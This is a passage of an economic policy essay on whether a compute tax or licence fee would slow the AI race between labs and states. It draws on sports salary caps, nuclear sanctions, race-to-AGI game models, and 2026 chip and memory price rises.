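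Baseball's luxury tax seems to affect clubs near the threshold but to have little visible effect on the richest, though we can't tell from their tax bills what they would have spent on players without it. A championship may be worth much more to the Dodgers, who have a large market, than to most clubs. In a Tullock contest, a 110 per cent tax on every dollar would cancel out only a 2.1-to-1 advantage in the value of the prize. A club with a larger advantage would still outspend an untaxed rival, though by less than before. Associated Press' *The Dodgers shattered MLB's spending record at $515 million in 2025* (2026) puts the club's payroll and tax at $515 million, seven times the lowest payroll in the league. A third of that total was tax and so bought no players.

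American football uses a hard limit instead. The National Football League capped each club's payroll at about $279 million in 2025, and clubs can't pay a tax to exceed the cap, though they can shift some of the cost of signing bonuses into later years. This rule prevents a payroll gap of seven to one. The cap restrains the richest clubs, which baseball's tax has failed to do, but that doesn't show that a cap reduces total spending. The league also makes clubs spend a minimum over several years, and a cap that makes rivals more evenly matched can encourage the weaker ones to spend more, as Che and Gale found for lobbying.

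Both leagues differ from AI because the number of excellent players is about the same whatever clubs pay. A payroll tax can therefore move players between clubs or lower their wages, but it can't reduce the total talent in the league. A compute tax, however, can reduce the number of chips that manufacturers make and labs use.

### Sanctions on nuclear programmes

A government that wants nuclear weapons may think they are worth almost any cost, although the contest is not winner-take-all, because nine states have them. Since the late 1970s, American law has threatened such governments with the loss of economic and military support. This penalty depends on whether a state has a weapons programme and hardly at all on the programme's size, so it is a test of the predictions about fixed costs and money already spent.

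In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) analyses a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. He finds that since the late 1970s sanctions have generally failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes already under way but have deterred states from starting them. The deterrent effect is strongest for countries that depend on the United States for trade, aid or protection. According to a Brown University profile of Miller, nearly a dozen states began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since.

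In *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of Miller's later book, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann notes that sanctions ended only three of 22 nuclear weapons programmes that had already started, or 14 per cent. The 22 exclude governments that never started because they expected unbearable sanctions. If 40 governments wanted a bomb and sanctions would cost 30 of them more than the bomb was worth, only the other ten would start. If sanctions then stopped one of those ten, their measured success rate would be 10 per cent, although they had prevented or ended 31 of the 40 possible programmes.

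The difference between this selection effect and the effect of sunk money matters for AI. A state that starts a programme despite a known threat of sanctions has shown that it values the bomb highly or can bear the sanctions, but a state that started before the threat existed has not. South Korea and Taiwan began their programmes before Congress passed its sanctions laws, and both gave them up under American pressure. Miller (2014) concludes in his doctoral thesis that sanctions can stop a running programme when the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of being punished.

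Today's AI labs resemble South Korea and Taiwan in that they entered the race without expecting a heavy compute tax or licence fee, so the 14 per cent figure would be too pessimistic a guide to how they would react. They might still resist because of what they have already spent or because they depend less on the government imposing the cost. Once a tax has been in place for years, the remaining labs will be those that can tolerate it, so further increases will look ineffective.

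In a review of Miller's book, Fuhrmann objects that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, only a few years before the sanctions laws, so some of the effect Miller attributes to sanctions may be due to the treaty. Miller replies that dependence on the United States still lowers the odds of a programme when he accounts for whether a state ratified the treaty. He adds that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty was in force but the sanctions laws were not.

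Julia Macdonald notes that exporting countries also began to restrict sales of nuclear technology in the mid-1970s. Miller doubts this explains the pattern, because export controls should have held back every country, but the states that stopped launching new programmes were those aligned with the United States. Jayita Sarkar thinks sanctions did little, since Washington waived them for India and overlooked Pakistan's programme when it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Miller accepts that enforcement was uneven but says policy still became much tougher than it was before 1964.

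Macdonald's stronger objection is that Miller mostly infers what governments thought from what they did, and a government might abandon a programme, or never begin one, for domestic reasons. Miller agrees that more evidence from inside those governments would have improved the book. His statistics make deterrence the most plausible explanation for the missing programmes, but they can't show that any particular government wanted a bomb and held back because of the cost.

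A cost also deters competitors only if they can avoid it by holding back. In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Miller argues that the United States has undermined its own threats by punishing states that complied. Sanctions on Iraq continued after it had dismantled its weapons programmes, and in 2018 Washington reimposed sanctions on Iran despite evidence that it was keeping to its nuclear agreement. A compute tax avoids this problem because a lab that buys fewer chips immediately pays less, whereas a licence fee stays the same until the lab leaves the race.

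### Which predictions held

The best-supported prediction is that effort falls as it becomes more expensive. Laboratory players reduce their effort when it costs more, even though they overspend, and bitcoin miners cut their computing power when their reward falls. The size of the cut is less certain. Miners cut their computing power by a much smaller proportion than their reward fell while their stock of machines was fixed, and no experiment described here shows how much people cut back.

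The richest or most efficient competitors also stayed in, as predicted. The Dodgers paid more each year, and the strongest miners survived each halving because their electricity was cheap. Their persistence is weak evidence about whether the cost worked, because the changes came from clubs near the threshold and from older machines.

The evidence that costs have most effect on those who haven't started comes only from the nuclear cases and is the least direct evidence here, because it depends on programmes that never existed. It suggests that a government would learn little about the effect of a well-publicised compute tax by watching the leading labs on the day it took effect, because some labs would already have decided not to build data centres and some companies would already have decided not to compete.

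## How large the racers think the prize is

Bitcoin miners know what their prize is worth at any moment, but nobody knows what winning an AI race would be worth. The best evidence of what the racers believe is what company heads say and how much their companies spend. These beliefs matter most for predicting the effect of fixed costs, because a lab that expects a bigger prize will accept a higher fee before it leaves the race, while a compute tax cuts its chip-hours by the same percentage whatever the size of the prize.

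### What company heads say

In 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the journalist Alex Heath that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side" (Zuckerberg and Heath, 2025, *Why Mark Zuckerberg is hyped on Meta's new glasses and superintelligence*). He said that if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) were possible in three years and Meta had built its data centres on the assumption that it would take five, the company would be "out of position" on what he expected to be the most important technology. Smith (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*, and Molla, in *Zuckerberg*, quote the same words. Molla also reports that Zuckerberg thought it "quite possible" that AI is a bubble.

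Zuckerberg's statement is weaker evidence about the size of the prize than it seems. Suppose that building early wastes $200 billion if superintelligence comes late, and that building late costs Meta some larger amount if it comes early. If early and late arrival are equally likely, building early is the better bet as long as the loss from building late exceeds $200 billion. If early arrival has only a 10 per cent chance, that loss must exceed $1,800 billion. Zuckerberg gave neither the loss nor the odds, and he didn't say how many chips Meta would buy if they cost more.

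Meta's spending pledge is worse evidence of how large the company thinks the prize is. Zuckerberg told President Trump at a White House dinner that Meta would invest at least $600 billion in the US through 2028. He was then heard on a live microphone apologising that he hadn't been sure what number Trump wanted. According to Smith, Meta's finance chief later said the figure covered all the company's US investment plans, including ordinary business operations.

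Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company Alphabet, made a similar argument in 2024. Alphabet had just spent $13.2 billion on capital expenditure in a quarter, nearly double the figure a year before, and a Barclays analyst asked him whether the industry might soon have built too much. Pichai answered that the risk of under-investing was "dramatically greater" than the risk of over-investing, according to Sherwood News and Fierce Network. Part of his reasoning was that Alphabet would still have the infrastructure if it over-invested. That makes over-investing less costly, so a company could hold this view without expecting an enormous prize.

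Company heads were still defending their spending in 2026, though they gave other reasons too. The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg announces $1 billion data center fund* (2026) describes an essay in which Zuckerberg justified massive infrastructure investment as a way to bring superintelligence to everyone. The people who made all these statements had to justify large budgets in public, so they had a reason to make the prize sound big. None of them said in these statements that the cost of chips doesn't matter.

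### What spending and market values imply

In the four-lab example, each lab spends $187.5 billion on a race for $1,000 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that Alphabet planned capital expenditure of $175 billion to $185 billion for 2026 alone, over three times its 2024 spending. Alphabet had raised the plan again by its second-quarter results, according to The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters*. Much of this money serves search and cloud customers. If a third of it went into the race and the race lasted three years, Alphabet would spend about $180 billion, which fits a prize of roughly $1,000 billion.

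Market values are compatible with a much larger prize. Fortune put Alphabet's value at $4 trillion, most of which probably reflects its existing businesses. Suppose investors attributed $500 billion of it to a race between four equal labs. Each lab's expected profit is a sixteenth of the prize, so the prize would be $8 trillion. Each lab would spend $1.5 trillion on the race, more than eight times what Alphabet plans to spend in 2026. If investors ignored the cost of racing and valued only a one-in-four chance of winning, the $500 billion would imply a prize of $2 trillion.

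Share prices don't directly show the $500 billion, so these estimates give only a rough range. They also count only money that shareholders could receive, but company heads and governments may want to win for other reasons.

### What a racer fears from losing

The prize is the difference between what a company is worth if it wins and what it is worth if it loses, so it grows when losing gets worse, even if winning is worth no more. Suppose a company would be worth $2,000 billion if it won and $1,500 billion if it lost. Its prize is $500 billion. If a rival's victory would instead leave the company worth $500 billion, its prize is $1,500 billion. In a race between four such companies, the larger prize would lead each to buy three times as many chip-hours. The fee needed to make one of them leave would rise from $31 billion to $94 billion, and a 200 per cent compute tax would be needed to return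 chip-hours to their previous level.

An established company may therefore have a larger prize than a start-up that would earn just as much by winning, because the established company could also lose existing business to a rival's system. That motive is still commercial, but Zuckerberg has also expressed a different fear. In The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*, he says he is much more worried about a few labs or people controlling something so capable. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal analysis of frontier AI, recommends treating the racers as basically rational actors who believe that winning would decide the fate of humanity. The analysis assumes this belief without measuring it.

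For governments, losing could mean falling behind a hostile power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of a superintelligence if they found lagging behind a rival unacceptable. Tan thinks the fear of being second already leads racers to undervalue waiting, and cites major labs that shut down their safety teams. Such teams might also be closed to save money or after an internal quarrel, so the closures are weak evidence of how much labs fear losing.

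A tax on winnings deters labs less when they race partly to keep a rival from winning. Suppose a lab's prize of $1,000 billion consists of $600 billion in profit and $400 billion that its owners would pay to stop a rival from winning. A 50 per cent tax on the winner's profit, with no relief for costs, leaves a prize of $700 billion. If every lab is in this position, chip-hours fall by 30 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if the whole prize were profit. A tax on chips reduces chip-hours equally under either motive, provided that the owners still weigh money against victory.

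### Racing for something that is bad on average

Firms can fear a rival enough to keep racing for a technology that they expect to harm them. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence, and safety, which lowers the chance of what they call doom. They find that above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving the technology has negative expected value for them. "Market size" seems to mean the number of firms, since Dziuda explains the results in those terms.

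Dziuda says firms would race in such a case because "other firms are racing" (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). The reason is the same in Tan's example, where the first player to deploy expects a loss but would lose more by letting its rival go first.

Such firms can still respond to costs. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings the technology forward, so a compute tax that reduced those resources should delay it, even above the critical market size. The tax's effect on safety is less clear because it depends on the number of firms. Below the critical size, extra resources can lower the risk of doom once someone reaches the technology, because firms spend some of them on safety. A tax would then delay the technology but make it more dangerous. Above the critical size, extra resources raise that risk, so a tax would make the technology safer as well as delaying it.

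Dziuda concludes that governments should sometimes limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. The usual case for a compute tax, by contrast, is that less computing power is safer regardless of the number of labs.

### When states would rather pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a disaster must be before self-interest would lead two rival states to stop developing superintelligence. Each state either races or pauses. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, so W is the gap between them, and when W = 1 the winner takes all. If the winner raced, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe, in which both states lose C.

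Two equal states each have a 50 per cent chance of winning if both race or both pause. If only one races, its chance rises by an amount that depends on σ, a parameter representing uncertainty about the technology. The racing state's chance is 82 per cent when σ is 0.1 and 68 per cent when σ is 0.2.

Comparing the payoffs gives two thresholds. Above the lower one, a state will pause if its rival does, and above the higher one, it will pause even if its rival races. The table applies the formulas to two equally capable states.

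| W | σ | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |

Between the thresholds, both states can settle on pausing, but either will race if it expects the other to. In a winner-take-all race with σ at 0.1, this happens when a catastrophe is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. Both thresholds fall when the loser gets 30 per cent as much as the winner.

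An added cost of racing, such as sanctions by other countries, would have the same effect as a worse catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good (C = 1) and σ is 0.1. In the winner-take-all race, a penalty worth 7 per cent of a safe win is enough to stop a state from racing if its rival has paused, but the penalty must be 22 per cent if the rival is racing. With W at 0.7, a state matches a rival's pause without any penalty, and a 13 per cent penalty makes it pause even if the rival races.

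A trailing state is harder to deter from racing. If the front-runner has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both states make the same choice, it pauses whatever its rival does once C exceeds 1.4, but the laggard matches the pause only if C exceeds 3.6. Between those values, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races, unlike in the patent races where followers gave up first. Here, only the risk of catastrophe discourages the laggard from racing, and a paused front-runner gives it a chance to catch up.

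Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause is becoming more likely because experts, the public and governments increasingly see losing control of AI as a serious risk. Their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes, which show concern but not how officials would weigh a catastrophe against losing the race. They accept that there is currently limited room for a pause. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

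### Concentrated profits and the price of energy

The strong form of the claim, that costs have no effect until a racer gives up, holds in one version of *Power Couple?*, the model of AI growth and energy. A single developer chooses a capability x, from 0 to a frontier of 1. Customers will pay θx^λ for it, where θ is the value of a frontier system and λ describes how fast that value rises with capability. The energy it needs is proportional to x^(1 + α), where α describes how fast energy use rises with capability.

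If λ is at least 1 + α, value rises at least as fast as energy use. A developer that pays the same price for all its energy then builds a frontier system or nothing, because if any capability is profitable, the frontier is at least as profitable. A small increase in the price of energy doesn't change what it builds, and a large enough one ends the project.

If λ is smaller than 1 + α, the developer chooses an intermediate capability and cuts it gradually as energy becomes more expensive. The study derives values of 1.98 for λ and 1.467 for α from European data. At these values, a 1 per cent rise in the energy price reduces energy use by about 5 per cent, far more than in a Tullock contest.

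In the American case, a frontier system is worth $109 billion to customers, and powering it entirely from the grid costs about $29 billion. The developer would build the frontier system regardless of the supply of renewable power until the price of fossil energy had risen by 284 per cent.

This strong result depends on the shape of the curve. The developer has no rivals and can't go beyond the frontier, so it has no reason to buy more energy once it gets there. Labs in a Tullock contest have no such ceiling, and they cut back even after a small price rise. The estimate of λ is also fragile because it uses three annual observations per region. The study presents its numbers as an illustration, though its classification of the American case stays the same under other estimation methods.

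Competition from a second developer makes both developers more sensitive to energy costs only when the market is moderate in size. With the American values, both still go to the frontier on mostly fossil power when the market size θ exceeds about $170 billion. The study describes a market that large as plausible because American investment in AI was about $286 billion in 2025.

### The case that the lead is not decisive

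Labs may be wrong to think that the first to get ahead will win everything. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks. Open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by about four months. If the odds depended on arrival dates as they do in Gan's scenario, a four-month lead over a single rival would give the leader a 57 per cent chance of winning the prize.

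Coming second has also paid well so far. When analysts asked Pichai in 2026 whether Google had ceded the frontier to OpenAI and Anthropic, he acknowledged that it was behind in coding. In the same quarter, Alphabet's revenue reached $119.8 billion, and its cloud revenue was 82 per cent higher than a year earlier. Some of that growth may have come from renting computers to other AI companies, which a lab without its own data centres couldn't do.

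Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that people may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that when a state races, its opponent becomes more likely to race too. If the prize is smaller than it looks and racing leads an opponent to compete harder, a state that considers only what it gains from speed will spend too much.

The 17 changes of leader so far don't rule out a decisive prize, because nobody has yet built a system that would let its owner pull away from everyone else. If such a system is possible, only the lead at the time it is built matters, and the earlier changes would mainly show how close the race is. Firms in patent races compete hardest when they are close together. The labs' present behaviour also depends on what they believe, and a lab that thinks the next lead will be permanent will spend accordingly even if it is wrong.

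### A smaller or shared prize

Gan's scenario shows that a race can depend strongly on how decisive the lead is. The table covers three labs with the same prize and varies how much arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning.

| Effect of arriving early | Share of compute used for research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 per cent | 55 months | 12 per cent |
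| Half the baseline | 8 per cent | 29 months | 49 per cent |
| Baseline | 50 per cent | 18 months | 75 per cent |
| Twice the baseline | 95 per cent (the maximum) | 15 months | 81 per cent |

Cutting the prize to a third of its size, while each lab's other value stays the same, has the same effect as making the lead half as decisive. These responses are so large partly because research compute is free in this scenario, so the labs' only reason to slow down is the risk of catastrophe, which is very high. Labs that paid for their chips and thought the danger was small would respond differently.

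A smaller prize can also weaken the effect of one lab's restraint. When one of three labs slows slightly, the others slow too if the prize is more than three times what each lab would be worth without it, but speed up if the prize is smaller than that.

Sharing the prize reduces effort but encourages participation. Suppose that in the four-lab race for $1,000 billion, the winner gets $600 billion and the other three get about $133 billion each. Winning is then worth only $467 billion more than losing, so each lab's spending falls from $187.5 billion to $87.5 billion. A 50 per cent compute tax would still cut the remaining chip-hours by a third.

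Each lab's expected profit, however, rises from $62.5 billion to $162.5 billion, because the labs spend less on chips that only offset each other's. If only labs that stay in the race can share the prize, a licence fee would have to exceed $162.5 billion to make one leave. If a company could collect its $133 billion without racing, a fee of just over $29 billion would be enough. Second prizes therefore slow a race, but they can also increase the number of labs in it if a lab has to compete to receive one.

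A smaller prize also makes ordinary customers a larger part of the reason to buy chips. Suppose a lab that only served customers would cut its chip-hours by 2 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in their price, while a lab that only raced would cut them by 1 per cent. A lab that gets half the value of its last chip from customers and half from racing would cut them by 1.33 per cent. If the customer-only lab would cut by just 0.5 per cent, the lab that does both would cut by 0.67 per cent. In both cases, a bigger prize moves the cut towards 1 per cent, not towards zero.

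## Scarce chips and the component price rises of 2026

In most of the models so far, a lab can buy as much computing power as it will pay for. In 2026 many buyers couldn't, because factories weren't making chips and memory fast enough. The common argument is strongest in a shortage, because although a tax reduces how much computing power labs want to buy, it may not reduce how much they get if they already want more than is available.

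### A tax that leaves every lab with the same chips

The four labs racing for $1,000 billion each want 187.5 billion units of computing power at today's price of $1 a unit. Suppose manufacturers can supply only 120 billion units to each. A 50 per cent tax raises the price to $1.50 and lowers what each lab wants to 125 billion units. That is still more than it can get, so it buys 120 billion, as it did before the tax. Each lab's demand falls to 120 billion only when the price reaches $1.56, so a tax below 56 per cent doesn't change how much computing power the labs get.

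| Compute tax | Units each lab wants | Units each lab gets | Cut in a shortage | Cut with plentiful chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 187.5 billion | 120 billion | | |
| 10 per cent | 170.5 billion | 120 billion | None | 9 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 125 billion | 120 billion | None | 33 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 93.8 billion | 93.8 billion | 22 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 200 per cent | 62.5 billion | 62.5 billion | 48 per cent | 67 per cent |

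During a shortage, the strong form of the claim therefore holds even for a tax on each unit of effort, because manufacturers can't increase supply. The labs are as sensitive to price as before.

The effect of a compute tax depends on the size of the prize only when chips are scarce. If the prize doubles to $2,000 billion, each lab wants 375 billion units, and a tax below 212 per cent has no effect on the labs' computing power.

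### Who pays the tax

The tax still costs somebody a lot of money. Who pays it depends on whether suppliers already charge the most that labs are willing to pay.

Suppose chip suppliers hold the price at $1 a unit, perhaps because of long contracts, and ration their supply. Each lab then spends $120 billion for a one-in-four chance of the prize. That chance is worth $250 billion, so the lab expects a profit of $130 billion. This is about twice what it would expect if chips were plentiful, because the shortage also limits its rivals. A 50 per cent tax on the lab's spending would reduce its expected profit by $60 billion. The lab would bear the whole tax and still buy every unit it could get.

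Now suppose suppliers have raised the price to $1.56, at which the labs want exactly 120 billion units each. The extra 56 cents is a scarcity profit. A 50 per cent tax can't raise the total price, because at a higher price the labs would buy less and leave some chips unsold. Suppliers therefore cut their own price to $1.04, the labs go on paying $1.56, and the whole tax comes out of the suppliers' profits. If suppliers were selling everything they could make, and one more unit costs 60 cents to make, they have no reason to cut output until the tax reaches 160 per cent.

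A tax on scarce computing power can fall on buyers in one part of the market and on sellers in another. On a July investor call, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, cited prices in the spot market, where customers buy computing power without a long contract, as a sign that demand exceeded supply (Microsoft, 2026). Buyers with older contracts were probably paying less than sellers could have charged by then, so a new tax would have fallen on them. Sellers in the spot market would have had to absorb most of it.

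It also matters whether the tax covers everyone. If it applied only to frontier labs, suppliers charging $1.56 would have no reason to cut their price, since they could sell to somebody else. Each lab would then pay $2.34 a unit and buy 80 billion, a third less than before. (This assumes that other customers would take the chips the labs gave up without a large fall in price.)

A general tax could leave the labs with more chips. If suppliers ration at a fixed price, a tax may lead some ordinary businesses to give up part of their allocation. If they release 40 billion units, each of the four labs can have 10 billion more. Epoch AI estimates that frontier developers probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so the other users have plenty to release.

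### Why the effect fades

The high price that keeps a tax from reducing labs' purchases also gives suppliers a reason to build factories. Suppose a unit costs $1 to supply, including the cost of a new factory. With no tax, suppliers who can sell at $1.56 keep building until they can supply each lab with 187.5 billion units and the price falls back to $1. With a 50 per cent tax, they stop building when labs pay $1.50, because suppliers then receive $1. At that price each lab buys 125 billion units.

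So supply per lab grows from 120 billion to 125 billion instead of 187.5 billion. The tax has no effect in its first year, but by the time the missing factories would have opened, each lab has a third less computing power than it would have had without the tax, which is the reduction the contest model predicts.

As supply catches up with demand, the tax rate above which the labs buy less falls. It is 25 per cent once suppliers can provide 150 billion units to each lab, and only 4 per cent at 180 billion. But if the labs' demand grows as fast as supply, the threshold stays at 56 per cent, and the shortage could keep lower taxes from reducing their purchases for years.

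### Memory prices in 2026

The rise in memory prices is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on how competitors respond to higher costs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Skyrocketing component prices push Big Tech capex to record $725 billion* (2026), the market research firm TrendForce reported that contract prices for DRAM, a computer's working memory, rose by about 95 per cent in the first quarter, and projected a further rise of 58 to 63 per cent in the second. If the projection was right, DRAM that cost $100 in late 2025 cost more than $300 by the spring. TrendForce also expected contract prices for NAND, the chips used for storage, to rise by 70 to 75 per cent in the second quarter.

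For a company building data centres, these increases worked much like a tax on one component, though no government imposed them. Three of the largest builders gave dollar figures for their higher budgets.

In the April call transcript published by Microsoft (2026), Hood said the company expected to invest roughly $190 billion in calendar 2026, as distinct from its financial year, which ends in June. That total included about $25 billion from higher component prices. She expected spending of just over $40 billion in the June quarter, including about $5 billion from the higher prices. That leaves at most $20 billion of the increase for the second half of the year, out of total spending of about $118 billion. On these numbers, higher component prices would add about 14 per cent to Microsoft's bill in the June quarter and up to 20 per cent in the second half.

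In April, Meta raised the top of its capital spending range from $135 billion to $145 billion. Its earnings release attributed the increase to "higher component pricing this year, particularly memory", according to Tom's Hardware, but Meta also faced rising costs for land, power and skilled workers, so memory may not account for the full $10 billion. Amazon kept its plan at $200 billion in April, then added about $20 billion in July. *Amazon lifts 2026 capex to US$220 billion* (Chen, 2026) reports that Amazon attributed the increase to memory alone.

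The contest model predicts that companies competing for a fixed prize will keep their budgets fixed when prices rise. The table shows how much less hardware each company would have bought if it had done so, assuming the companies' explanations are correct.

| Company | 2026 plan at the old prices | 2026 plan at the new prices | Cut in purchases on a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (top of range) | $135 billion | $145 billion | 7 per cent |
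| Microsoft | $165 billion | $190 billion | 13 per cent |
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | 9 per cent |

Microsoft's total includes buildings, which contain no memory. About two thirds of its spending in the March quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly processors. If that share held for the year and the whole $25 billion increase fell on these assets, they would cost $127 billion instead of $102 billion, a rise of 25 per cent. A fixed hardware budget would then buy a fifth less.

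None of the three companies announced a cut like that. All of them raised their budgets, and if their explanations are complete, they planned to buy the same hardware as before at higher prices. The elasticity would then be zero, as the common argument suggests.

### The plans by October

Microsoft's forecast for calendar 2026 has since fallen to about $170 billion, mostly because of an accounting change rather than a delayed response to cost. In July, Microsoft extended the expected life of its data centres from 15 to 25 years, which moved many future leases into a category that doesn't count as capital expenditure. That alone lowered the forecast from $190 billion to about $175 billion, and Hood said the investment plan was otherwise unchanged.

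The last $5 billion cut came in October. ANI's *Microsoft Revenue Rises 19% To USD 92.3 Bn* (2026) says that the new figure partly reflects delayed deliveries of capacity. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the September quarter, below its forecast of $50 billion, and CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* quotes its head of investor relations blaming late deliveries by outside suppliers. If he is right, the shortfall is another effect of scarcity and isn't evidence of how higher prices affect spending.

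In October, Meta (2026) raised the bottom of its spending range, narrowing it to between $135 billion and $145 billion. It has left the top unchanged since April, so it has become more certain of its spending without planning to spend more.

### What happened to quantities

Budgets don't show how much hardware companies bought, and direct figures are scarce. TrendForce cut its forecast for the growth of server shipments in 2026 from 20 per cent to 13 per cent, or about 6 per cent fewer servers than it had expected. It attributed the cut to shortages of parts, mainly power-management chips and small controllers with waiting times of 35 to 40 weeks. Shipments were still growing, at a rate limited by supply.

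Other inputs were also short. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia had booked more than half of the 2026 output of an advanced packaging process it needs for its chips, and that all of the year's NAND output was already committed. Large power transformers took about 128 weeks to arrive, according to the same report, and spending more would not have shortened the wait.

Microsoft said it added a gigawatt of data-centre capacity in each of the March and June quarters, and both times it expected to roughly double its total capacity in two years. Martin (2026), in *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*, reports that it opened 24 data centres in the September quarter, after 31 in the June quarter. There is therefore no sign that memory prices shrank its building programme between April and July. Data-centre construction is only a rough guide to chip purchases, though, because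 companies plan sites and power connections years ahead, and the number of chips a gigawatt can run depends on their type.

Demand for personal computers, by contrast, weakened. Hood said in April that she expected Windows revenue from PC makers to fall by a percentage in the high teens in the June quarter, attributing about six points of that to a smaller market as memory costs raised PC prices. It fell only 5 per cent, because PC makers and their distributors kept building up stocks as component prices rose. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, its earnings release for the September quarter, shows a larger drop of 22 per cent in revenue from Windows licences and devices. Only part of this was a response to price, since the end of support for Windows 10 had lifted sales a year earlier and distributors still held plenty of stock.

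Still, the contrast fits the theory of a shortage. Memory supply was limited, and data centres took 70 per cent of it. The price rose until some buyers cut back, and PC buyers did so before cloud companies. A tax on data centres alone would instead have left more memory for laptops.

### Did the companies really ignore the price?

The episode is a flawed test because the companies raising their budgets also caused the price rise. Suppose supply is fixed at 120 billion units for each of the four labs, and the prize rises from $640 billion to $1,000 billion. With the smaller prize, each lab wants exactly 120 billion units at $1 each. With the larger one, the price has to reach $1.56 before demand falls back to what suppliers can make. Each lab still gets 120 billion units but spends $187.5 billion instead of $120 billion.

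When supply is fixed, budgets rise in step with prices whatever the elasticity of demand. Here both rise by 56 per cent, so somebody who saw only those figures would conclude that the labs didn't care about cost, even though their elasticity is minus 1 throughout. A fire at a large memory factory would be a much better experiment, because it would raise prices without increasing demand for chips.

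The growth in spending makes it more likely that demand caused the price rises. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $725 billion in 2026 (counting the top of each range), up from $410 billion in 2025. Excluding the $35 billion that Microsoft and Meta had attributed to higher costs by April, the rise is 68 per cent. If higher prices had reduced purchases by 10 or 15 per cent, the effect would be hard to see in a rise that large.

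It is also unclear what the companies would have spent if memory prices had not risen. Microsoft's $165 billion is what its planned hardware would have cost at the old prices. Hood said she separated out the price effect to "give you a sense on volumes". The April announcement is consistent with two possibilities. If price did not affect how much hardware Microsoft bought, it would have spent $165 billion at the old prices and got the same hardware. If it responded as the contest model predicts, it would have spent $190 billion anyway and got 15 per cent more.

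Amazon fits the contest model less easily, because it raised a spending plan it had already published and attributed the increase to memory prices alone. But demand for its cloud services was rising too. In April it had reported $364 billion of contracted future cloud revenue, and a new deal with Anthropic, worth $100 billion over a decade, was about to add more than a quarter to that. A company that wanted to spend 10 per cent more because of rising demand, and faced prices 10 per cent higher, would have spent $220 billion on the hardware it had originally planned to buy. Memory prices were also easier to explain to investors than a desire for more data centres. The companies may therefore have overstated how much of the increase was due to prices, though their figures don't show by how much.

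### Landlords and racers

Another reason for caution is that these companies sell most of the computing power they buy. Hood said nearly 90 per cent of Microsoft's cloud revenue in the year to June came from customers other than developers of frontier models. Revenue from Azure, its main cloud business, grew by 40 per cent in the March quarter, 43 in the June quarter and 48 in the September quarter, and Microsoft expected growth of 49 to 50 per cent in the December quarter. When Microsoft got more capacity out of its existing machines, customers bought it within the quarter.

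A company in that position will keep buying even if it has no interest in a race. If a server costs $1 and brings in $1.60 over its life after other expenses, it is still worth buying at $1.15 or $1.50. Higher costs also reach customers. Hood said in July that newer contracts reflected the higher component prices, and she argued that customers who bought their own servers would find the increases even harder to bear. Expensive memory may have sent some of them to the cloud and raised demand there.

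Existing commitments limited how far the companies could cut back in 2026. By April Microsoft had signed contracts for $627 billion of future revenue, about a quarter of it due within 12 months, and it needed machines to serve those customers. This resembles the half-finished project in the section on races over time, where even a large cost rise comes too late to stop the work. However, Hood told investors that processors have fairly short lead times, so Microsoft could slow its purchases if demand changed, and that it could also delay much of its building work. She was answering a question about overbuilding and had an incentive to sound flexible, but if she was right, Microsoft could have bought less in the second half of the year and chose not to.

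Meta is a closer match for a racing lab, because it earns most of its money from advertising and uses its computing power largely for its own products and models. Its response was the least clear of the three, because the extra $10 billion covered more than memory and was at the top of a wide range.

The memory episode shows almost nothing about the labs that rent from cloud companies, which are the competitors of most interest. Dwarkesh estimates that a lab's computing power kept tripling each year while rental prices rose. This suggests that higher prices didn't stop the labs' growth, but not how fast they would have grown at lower prices. The effect of a price rise also depends on the terms of a lab's contract. Anthropic's contract with Amazon is for a sum in dollars, $100 billion. If its terms let Amazon charge more for each chip-hour, that sum will buy Anthropic fewer of them, as in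 the contest model. If the terms fix the price, Amazon bears the extra cost and Anthropic's computing power doesn't change.

### How far the episode applies to a tax

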